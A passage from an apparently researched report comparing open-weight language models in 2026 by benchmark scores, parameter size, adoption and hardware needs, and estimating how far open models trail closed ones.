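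Because the two Kimi models share one architecture, comparing them shows the effect of the extra training unusually clearly. If Artificial Analysis had rescored K3 by late October, that training added at least 14 points on the index. Thinking Machines Lab reports 8.1% for K3 on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Artificial Analysis later measured 34% for K3.1 Pro. The gain was smaller on PMPP-Hard, a set of 69 tasks in speeding up code for graphics chips. With ten hours per attempt, K3 solved an average of 55.75 tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 60.5. K3 had less room to improve on PMPP-Hard, but the larger gain on Terminal-Bench-Science also fits the suspicion that Moonshot trained heavily on terminal tasks.

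Raschka warns that index scores alone can't show why one model scores higher than another, because training data, post-training and reasoning settings affect the scores as well as architecture. Architecture can't explain the difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro, but the practice tasks and the amount of computation both changed, so nobody outside Moonshot can say which mattered more.

DeepSeek relied more on design. According to *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026), V4.1 Flash adds separate encoder and decoder blocks, a way of sharing the attention cache, new connections between layers and a memory called Engram. Engram is a large table in which the model looks up stored information about short sequences of tokens. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, so a developer can add knowledge to the model without greatly increasing the computation per token. Engram may partly explain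 why V4.1 Flash does so well with only 16 billion active parameters, but we can't tell from the model's index score how much Engram contributed.

GLM-5.3's case looks more like K3.1 Pro's. It has 753 billion parameters, the same number Willison gives for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai probably kept the same base and trained it further. On PMPP-Hard, GLM-5.3 solved 52.5 tasks on average, up from 42 for GLM-5.2.

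Amazon built Ergo to run fast on its own chips. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports more than 400 output tokens per second on Amazon's standard service and 2,200 in a limited preview on its newest hardware. Users who download the weights probably won't get those speeds. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easy the model would initially be to run elsewhere. Ergo's speed lets an agent do more work in a given time, but it doesn't explain the model's scores.

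### The leaders at each size

The next table covers only models with more than 150 billion total parameters. It includes estimated scores for Ergo and Muse Spark Open.

| Size | Best Chinese model | Best Western model |
|---|---|---|
| **By total parameters** | | |
| 150–400B | GLM-5.3-Flash (no version 5 score) | Inkling-Small (13) |
| 400–700B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33) | Inkling 2 Small (31) |
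| 700B–1.2T | Hy4 (35) | Ergo (31–42) |
| Above 1.2T | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | None |
| **By active parameters** | | |
| Below 20B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33) | Inkling 2 Small (31) |
| 20–45B | GLM-5.3 (32) | Muse Spark Open (20s) |
| 45–60B | Hy4 (35) | Ergo (31–42) |
| Above 60B | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | None |

Chinese developers lead in nearly every class. The most likely exception is the class that includes Hy4, where Amazon's Ergo leads by either measure if its true score is 36 or more.

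GLM-5.3 benefits most when models are grouped by active parameters instead of total parameters. By total parameters, it is in the same size class as Hy4 and scores lower, but by active parameters it leads a different size class. That lead means little, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is smaller by both measures and scores one point higher.

Whether GLM-5.3-Flash is on the size frontier probably depends on the measure used. It has 320 billion total parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and it beat the larger K2-Horizon on an older version of the index. But it has 18 billion active parameters to DeepSeek's 16 billion, and it scored about half as high as DeepSeek's model on FrontierCode in Thinking Machines Lab's comparison (14.2% against 28.5%). It is a good choice for someone short of memory, but someone paying for computation would probably do better with DeepSeek's model.

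By either measure, the other models on the frontier are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Inkling 2 Small just misses the frontier because it is slightly larger than DeepSeek's model in both total and active parameters and scores two points lower. The table from Inkling's own developer also shows DeepSeek's model ahead on four of the five coding and research tests run on both models.

K2-Horizon and Beam score well below frontier models. Both score 18 and have 23 billion active parameters, although K2-Horizon has a quarter fewer total parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a desktop computer, scores 20.

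### How the American lead changed hands

Four American companies in turn led the country's open-weight models within about six months. NVIDIA took the lead at the end of May 2026, when Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 48 on the version of the index then in use, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 33 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). China's Kimi K2.6 scored 54. Thinking Machines Lab entered in July with Inkling, which had 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active.

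Meta overtook both on 15 October by releasing the weights of a model that had been closed since April. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports some of Meta's own results. On JobBench, a test of agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, Inkling 31.1 and Nemotron 3 Ultra 27.2. Muse Spark Open also beat every listed rival, including Chinese models, on MCP-Atlas, where a model must work out which of 220 tools to use. It was weaker at coding, scoring 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against 85 for Kimi K3. Lambert, who has no stake in Meta, agreed that it was the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

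That lead lasted about a month. Inkling 2 Small beat Muse Spark Open on all five coding and research tests for which Thinking Machines Lab gave both scores, including FrontierCode, where it scored 25.4% to Muse Spark Open's 7.6%. It also scored higher on all seven when Amazon later compared the two on its coding tests. Once Thinking Machines Lab released the weights in mid-November, it had the best American open-weight model.

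Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small is a large model, with more than twice the 276 billion parameters of Inkling-Small, which the company released in July. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) presented that earlier model as a match for the original Inkling at about a quarter of its size. Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher on the index than Inkling-Small.

Most of the gain was in work with tools. Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 5% to 46% on AutomationBench-AA and from 5% to 25% on FrontierCode. Despite the extra parameters, the model answered only 34% of factual questions correctly, up from 32%. It gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it attempted 53% of the questions, down from 77%.

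Thinking Machines Lab attributes the model's performance to more efficient early training and one large run of reinforcement learning, which included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks in several harnesses. For many of these tasks, an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests. The company also tested early versions with real users in the coding tool OpenCode, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

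The new model writes about 150,000 tokens per index task, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and the cost per task rose from $0.20 to $1.18. That is still cheap for its score, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same score at $7.77 per task. The new model can no longer take audio as input. PyTorchKR found that it now splits the same Korean text into about 31% more tokens, which makes some uses more expensive for Korean customers.

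Amazon took the lead on 1 December with Ergo, which probably beats Inkling 2 Small on the index and clearly beats it on long coding tasks, though EconoTimes reports that Inkling 2 Small remains stronger in general chat. Ergo is worth trying for an American company that wants the most capable coding agent, but a company that mostly needs a chat assistant has little reason to pay for the larger model.

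### Which models people use

The highest-scoring models aren't always the most used, and each available figure measures a different kind of use. The table shows early September data from Interconnects' directory. The directory's Relative Adoption Metric compares a model's early downloads with a benchmark, and a value above 1 means the downloads exceed that benchmark.

| Model | Downloads in 30 days | Relative adoption after 7 days | OpenRouter tokens per day |
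|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 761,400 | 4.94 | 1.8 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 410,100 | 3.39 | Not listed |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision (experimental) | 251,600 | 2.81 | Not listed |
| Hy4 preview | 6,400 | 0.06 | 1.9 trillion |
| K2-Horizon | 1,200 | Too new | Not listed |

Hardly anyone downloaded the Hy4 preview, yet it processed more text on OpenRouter than GLM-5.3-Flash and at one point ranked first there. Most of its users evidently reached it through a hosted service. Neither downloads nor OpenRouter usage alone is a reliable measure of its popularity.

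OpenRouter is only a small part of the market. In August, the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twenty times Hy4's figure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate that this was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They attribute the demand to the models' quality. They argue that "no one actually used R1", DeepSeek's model from January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

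Chinese models lead in total use partly because there are more good ones. But when a Western and a Chinese model have similar performance and size, Lambert finds that the Western one gets "astonishingly more adoption", even though the Chinese one is usually released first. Some Western companies probably avoid Chinese models for legal or security reasons, which would produce this pattern. Together, these findings suggest that Chinese developers would lose many users if Western models became equally good.

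DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small make a good comparison because they are nearly the same size and two points apart. On 22 November, Artificial Analysis listed 27 hosts for DeepSeek's model and 4 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 had 29 and Beam had 5. This seems to contradict Lambert, but Inkling's weights had been out for two weeks at most. That explains only part of the gap at most, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had 19 hosts after eighteen days, although companies that already ran Kimi K3 could switch to it easily. The number of hosts is also a poor guide to how many customers each one has. Usage figures for the two models in early 2027 would be a much better test.

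Lambert expected Muse Spark Open to benefit from the preference for Western models. He thought its licence was most likely to hold it back, though he noted that licences had not so far determined which models people adopt. About a month after Meta released the model, a better American one was available under Apache 2.0.

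## Which developers lead among models that run on one machine

Chinese developers lead less clearly among models that fit on one machine than among the largest ones. In the smallest class, the best model comes from the United Arab Emirates and the runner-up from the United States. At laptop size, Alibaba and the American startup Thinking Machines Lab are tied. A Chinese model is well ahead only in the class between 40 and 150 billion parameters.

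The table gives early December 2026 scores on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models of every size on one scale.

| Total parameters | Best Chinese model | Best Western model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4B | MiniCPM5-2B (222) | LFM3-1.7B (229) |
| 4–40B | Qwen4-35B-A3B (300) | Inkling 2 Mini (300) |
| 40–150B | Ling-3.2-air (307) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (282) |
| Above 150B | Kimi K3.1 Pro (337) | Ergo (323) |

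Small gaps on this index mean little. Nanbeige4.3-33B fell from 306 to 299 between two recent versions of the list, presumably because Artificial Analysis recalculated the scale rather than because the model changed.

### Phones

The scores in this table come from Artificial Analysis's *微型开放权重 AI 模型比较(≤4B)*. The memory figures in this and the next two tables cover only the weights.

| Model | Developer | Total | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index |
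|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | IFM, United Arab Emirates | 3.7B | 1.9 GB | 239 |
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI, US | 1.7B | 0.9 GB | 229 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB, China | 2.6B | 1.3 GB | 222 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | IBM, US | 3B | 1.5 GB | 196 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Alibaba, China | 2.3B | 1.2 GB | 178 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | NVIDIA, US | 4B | 2.0 GB | 177 |

K2 Horizon 3.7B and LFM3-1.7B are both on the size frontier. LFM3 is less than half the size of K2 Horizon and scores only 10 points lower, so it is probably the better choice for a phone that has to keep other apps in memory. Alibaba is weak in this class mainly because its entries are old. Its best, Qwen3 4B 2507, is from 2025 and ranks fourth, just behind MiniCPM5-2B.

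K2 Horizon 3.7B also scores within a point of gpt-oss-120b, the 117-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in August 2025. But it isn't a full substitute, because Li's tests of obscure facts suggest that the larger model still contains far more factual knowledge.

The Allen Institute for AI has no model among the leaders in any of the three classes, but it publishes more about its models than almost any other developer. Around the start of December it released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with training checkpoints, code and logs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. The models will be of more interest to researchers studying how small models learn than to users who want the best phone assistant.

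### Laptops and single graphics cards

A consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold any model in the next table at 4 bits, with some room left for the text being processed. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, which ranks Qwen3.8-27B fourth but prints no score for it. The table therefore gives that model a range based on the scores of the models ranked just above and below it.

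| Model | Developer | Total | Active | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba, China | 35B, plus 22B in add-on modules | 3B | 17.5 GB without the add-ons | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 26B | 5.4B | 13 GB | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige, China | 33B | All | 16.5 GB | 299 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba, China | 27B | All | 13.5 GB | 275–299 |
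| K2 Horizon 32B | IFM, United Arab Emirates | 32B | All | 16 GB | 273 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | 30B | All | 15 GB | 268 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | OpenBMB, China | 15B | 2.8B | 7.5 GB | 264 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | IFM, United Arab Emirates | 7B | All | 3.5 GB | 256 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | 30.7B | All | 15.4 GB | 253 |

Qwen3.8-27B is probably near the top of its size range. It scored 303 in an earlier list, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, three points behind Nanbeige.

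Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, two weeks after Inkling 2 Mini. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that it scores 25 points on the Intelligence Index, against 20 each for Inkling 2 Mini, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8-27B. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The Progress Index draws on more tests, so Qwen4 presumably does less well on some of those outside the main nine. Qwen4 is the one to try first for work that resembles the nine tests, which are mostly long tasks with tools.

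Qwen4's size depends on which parts are counted. The 智东西 report gives 35 billion parameters for the language model, 20 billion for an "n-gram embedding" and 2 billion for a module that predicts several tokens at once. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion in total. The n-gram embedding is a lookup table much like DeepSeek's Engram, and it doesn't have to sit in the graphics card's memory, so 35 billion is the more useful number for someone choosing a card. Unsloth's 3-bit version needs 18 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk space, so it can run on a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory. If Artificial Analysis counted all 57 billion parameters, Qwen4 would move up a class and rank second there, and Inkling 2 Mini would lead the laptop class alone.

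Inkling 2 Mini's active parameter count has a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) describes the model as a looped transformer, which passes each token through some layers more than once. If the count of 5.4 billion includes each weight only once, it understates the computation per token.

Several well-known model families have fallen behind at this size. In April, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 30B each scored about 24 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, against 42 for Qwen3.5-27B. IBM's Granite-4.2-30B scored only 16.5 in September. Mistral has no model among the leaders in this class.

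### Workstations and single data-centre cards

Models in the next class need about 37 to 64 GB of memory at 4 bits, so they fit on one 80 GB data-centre card or a desktop computer with a lot of shared memory. The scores are from Artificial Analysis' *中型开放权重 AI 模型比较(40B-150B)*.

| Model | Developer | Total | Active | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.2-air | InclusionAI, China | 124B | 5.5B | 62 GB | 307 |
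| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA, US | 120B | 12B | 60 GB | 282 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | NVIDIA, US | 74B | 9B | 37 GB | 265 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | Alibaba, China | 125B | 10B | 62.5 GB | 261 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral, France | 128B | All | 64 GB | 255 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 117B | 5.1B | 58.5 GB | 240 |

Ling-3.2-air has a large lead, but it is new. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranked Nemotron 3.5 Super VL first with 284 points, three ahead of an older Ling model. No outside company was hosting Ling-3.2-air yet in early December, so a buyer would first need to check that its weights are available. Nemotron had nine hosts and ran at 338 tokens a second.

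A model in this class needs about four times as much memory as one in the laptop class, but the gain in performance is small at best. Ling leads Qwen4-35B-A3B by only 7 points on the Progress Index and trails it by 2 on the Intelligence Index (23 against 25). Every other model in the table scores below the three laptop leaders. Mistral Medium 3.5 scores a point below K2 Horizon 7B, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. The extra memory is more useful to someone who needs a model to recall facts without a search tool.

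The table omits a strong candidate, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* describes a main model of 125 billion parameters with 51 billion more in n-gram embeddings, and 6 billion active. The total of 176 billion would put it among the large models, which may be why Artificial Analysis doesn't list it in this class. It scored 45.6 in September, when the much larger GLM-5.3 scored 48.6, so it probably belongs near the top of this class if the embeddings can stay in cheaper memory. Alibaba released it under its own licence rather than Apache 2.0, so companies should read the terms before using it.

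### How the contest differs from the one among the largest models

The top four models above 150 billion parameters on the Progress Index are all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. In each of the three smaller size classes, at least one of the top two models comes from outside China. One likely reason is that small models need much less computation and are therefore cheaper to train, so a startup such as Liquid AI or a research institute such as IFM can compete with Alibaba.

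The lead also changes often. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis called OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100 data-centre card, and gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that could run on a consumer card (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI has no newer open model among the leaders, and gpt-oss-120b is now 67 points behind Ling-3.2-air. By April 2026, Alibaba and Google led at laptop size. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and Alibaba overtook it with Qwen3.8-27B the same month.

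Developers also restrict small models less than large ones. Meta attached custom terms to Muse Spark Open but released the smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept its largest new model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, closed. Alibaba has promised more small and medium Qwen4 models, so it may remain a leader among models that run on laptops even if it stops competing among the largest open-weight models.

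### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Qwen3.5 offers a good comparison because Alibaba released a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model of similar size at the same time. The scores are from the April version of the Intelligence Index.

| | Qwen3.5-27B (dense) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Operations per token | 54 billion | 6 billion |
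| Intelligence Index | 42 | 37 |
| Tokens written during the index | 98 million | 100 million |

The dense model scored 5 points higher and needed 4 GB less memory, but it did nine times as much arithmetic per token. The family's larger mixture of experts, with 122 billion parameters and 10 billion active, matched the dense model's score of 42 using more than four times the storage but well under half the arithmetic per token.

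On a home computer, the difference in speed is large. NVIDIA's RTX 3090, an older gaming card, can read about 936 GB from memory per second. A dense 27B model at 4 bits has to read 13.5 GB for each token, so generating one token at a time, it can't exceed about 69 tokens per second. A user quoted by 智东西 got 123 tokens per second from Qwen4-35B-A3B on the same card. That is far below the model's theoretical limit of more than 600, so other parts of the calculation must be limiting its speed.

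Qwen4 also scores higher than the dense Qwen3.8-27B, but its newer training and design contribute to that lead as well as its experts. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the dense model takes 28.8 minutes and costs $3.53 per task, at 64 tokens a second. Qwen4 takes 14.9 minutes and costs $0.55, at 230 tokens a second. It generates tokens 3.6 times as fast but finishes tasks only about twice as fast, which implies that it writes more. Multiplying time by speed gives roughly 206,000 tokens per task for Qwen4 and 111,000 for Qwen3.8-27B. These figures suggest the opposite of Alibaba's claim that the Qwen4 series thinks more concisely.

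Someone with a slow machine may therefore prefer a model that writes less. By the same calculation, Muse Glimmer uses about 26,000 tokens per task. It appears to be dense and so generates each token slowly, but on an RTX 3090 it could in principle finish an average task in about 7 minutes. Qwen4 would need about 28 minutes at the speed that user measured. Muse Glimmer scores 32 points lower than Qwen4 on the Progress Index, so its answers will more often be wrong.

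The memory a model needs for the text it is processing can matter as much as the memory for its weights. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives 52 KiB per token for Muse Glimmer, 64 KiB for Qwen3.6 27B and 840 KiB for Gemma 4 31B, all at 16 bits. A 50,000-token document would take about 2.7 GB with Muse Glimmer and 3.3 GB with Qwen. Gemma needs 16 times as much as Muse Glimmer, so it can fill a consumer card much sooner even though their weights are similar in size. Qwen4 saves memory by combining linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, with sparse attention, which processes each token using only some of the earlier ones.

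### How developers make small models strong

One method is to distill a larger model in the same family. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in a text. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the small "student" also learns which other tokens were plausible. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

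Developers also train small models on much more text than their size seems to justify. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that about 20 tokens of text per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is 4,500 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. A larger model trained on less text would reach a lower loss for the same money, but the developer pays for training only once, and users benefit from the smaller model every time they run it.

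Reinforcement learning, the next step, works less well when a small model almost never solves a task, because there are few successes to reward. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with distillation, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. Alibaba trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and training moves its probability for each token closer to the teacher's.

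| Further training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. It also raised the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. In this experiment, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and distillation also taught it to solve a few new ones. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore favours companies that already own a strong large model, which they can use as a teacher without publishing it.

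A developer can also shrink a finished model. Multiverse Computing cut gpt-oss-120b to 58.7 billion parameters, about half its original size. The smaller model scores 225 on the Progress Index, compared with 240 for the original.

It is harder to tell how much each method contributes to a commercial release's performance. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B outperformed Qwen3-235B-A22B, a predecessor almost seven times its size. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* credits better architecture, data and reinforcement learning, but all three changed at once.

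### Which small model suits which task

Alibaba's small models lead by the most in coding and tool use. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* reports Alibaba's own figures, in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat Gemma 4 31B by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 1.7 on the science test GPQA. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* reports that the model led Muse Glimmer by 21.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but by only 2.5 on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

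Independent results are less one-sided. When Artificial Analysis tested the two leaders in April, Qwen3.5-27B had the higher total, but Gemma 4 31B beat it by almost 4 points on both a terminal test and a scientific coding test. Gemma also used 39 million tokens, compared with Qwen's 98 million. With reasoning switched off, Gemma used 7 million tokens and scored 7 points lower, which could be a good tradeoff for quick questions on a laptop.

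Even among Alibaba's models, the best one for code depends on the coding task. Qwen4-35B-A3B beat the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on DeepSWE, 61.8 to 58.7, but lost on FrontierCode, 16.1 to 27.1. Its clearest win was on a medical test, HealthBench Professional, where it scored 47.4 to Flash-Next's 34.8.

The April leaders were close on image tasks. On MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions about pictures and diagrams, Qwen3.5-27B scored 75% and Gemma 4 31B scored 73%. Their skill in languages other than English is harder to judge. Raschka points out that the Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text tasks, so its ranking is little help in predicting how well a model writes Polish or Swahili. Anyone who needs another language will learn more by comparing two or three of the leaders on their own texts.

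### How soon a closed model's score reaches a consumer card

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open-weight model that runs on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Results since then mostly fall within that range.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. About six and a half months later, on about 25 February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.5-27B, which matched GPT-5 at medium effort on the Intelligence Index. The lag would be longer if measured against GPT-5 at its highest effort. Epoch AI's capability scale is also less favourable to small models. Its *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives a related mixture-of-experts model a score of 144, six below GPT-5. Under Epoch's formula, those scores would correspond to about 43% on the ARC-AGI puzzles for the Qwen model and 72% for GPT-5.

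A rough update based on the Progress Index puts Qwen3.8-27B about seven months behind closed models. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B scored the same as GPT-5 at medium effort in April and now has 261 on the index, so GPT-5 should be near 261 too. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 368 in November 2026, about 15 months after GPT-5, so closed models gained about 7 points a month. At a steady pace, they would have passed the high 290s in January 2026, and Qwen3.8-27B probably reached that level in August.

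Since then, the best score on a consumer card has barely changed on this index, and by early December these models were about ten months behind. The lag shrinks with each good release and grows until the next. The estimated lag would be shorter if closed models improved faster in 2026 than in late 2025, because they would then have passed the high 290s later. It would be longer for someone running the model at 4 bits, since hosts often run these models at higher precision.

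The lag is also much longer for factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. Even Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored only −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models can't close this gap by reasoning for longer, so people who run one at home should give it a search tool for factual questions.

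## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most estimates put the best open-weight models two to six months behind the best closed models that the public can use. The usual measure is the lag at release:

lag = date the weights came out − date a public closed model first reached the same score

On 3 December 2026, Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to calculate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was then 64 days, or 52 if counted to Kimi's announcement on 23 October. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

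Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which scores 323, on 1 December. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 175 days earlier, on 9 June.

A lag in days measures how long ago closed models first reached an open model's level, but they may have improved a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with a score of 368, which is 31 points above Kimi. Closed models have gained an average of roughly 7 points a month since GPT-5, and at that pace a 31-point gain takes more than four months.

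### The gap between the Chinese and American leaders

On 3 December, Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed models, and Kimi, the leading Chinese one, was 93 days behind. The 84-day difference, about three months, is the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The two models' lags at release differ by 111 days because Ergo also came out 27 days after Kimi.

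Comparing Ergo directly with Chinese models gives a similar answer. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 27 July, so a closed model had matched its score by April. No closed model reached Ergo's score until June, so K3 must score lower than Ergo. If no earlier Chinese model had beaten K3, the first Chinese model to reach Ergo's score came out between 27 July and 4 November, which puts Ergo between 27 and 127 days behind it.

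This gap doesn't measure the two countries' overall ability, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed. For much of 2026, few American companies competed in large open-weight models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻, summarises Hugging Face's figures for January to July. Each month's largest Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips.

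### Why the estimates differ

Other analysts have measured the lag with different tests and rules. Epoch AI averaged the lag on its Capabilities Index over the first five months of 2026. Mozilla fitted a trend to data from METR, a research group that rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete half the time. Hugging Face took its range from the AI World composite ranking, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, applies Raschka's formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Cloutier and colleagues combined four tests of agents into one score.

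| Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2.1 months |
| Progress Index | Ergo at release | 5.7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| METR task lengths | Mozilla's September 2026 edition | 4.4 months |
| AI World ranking | Autumn 2026 | 2–5 months |
| Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
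| Four agent tests | Kimi K2.6 against Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |

The measured lag between the same two models can depend on the choice of test. On the Progress Index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. But on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for that period, R1 scored about 12 points below o1-preview. DeepSeek didn't close that gap until it released an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

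The estimated lag also depends on how Epoch treats ties. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

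Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of about 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule Kimi was at least five months behind. If the looser rule treated Kimi as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with GPT-5.2, which scored 154 in December, the lag would be about two and a half months, counted from the release of the next better models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on 5 February.

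Raschka's figures at release give each model's lag when it is shortest, while Epoch's average also includes the days just before a new open-weight leader appears, when the lag is longest. This alone could explain much of the difference between the two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Epoch's average of four months.

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, and found that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight one can. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, completes 12-hour tasks half the time, so the open-weight equivalent would complete tasks of about seven hours at the same rate.

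### Whether the gap is narrowing

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open-weight developers need to catch up halves with each new era of AI. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024. Open-weight developers then took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the first reliable agent. But this pattern is based on just three eras, and it depends on which closed model marks the start of each one. If the agent era had started with GPT-5.2, its catch-up time would have been six months.

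Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has grown slightly. In October 2025, it put the average since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points on its index. Its estimate for early 2026 was four months and 8 points. The 8-point figure has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, so the increase in points may be chance.

One forecast made by extending a trend line has already failed. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post from June, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. On the latest version of the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

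Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Part of the open-weight developers' speed comes from following others, and they would lose that advantage as they drew level. It would therefore be a mistake to project from these rates that the gap will close in about eleven months.

### Unreleased models

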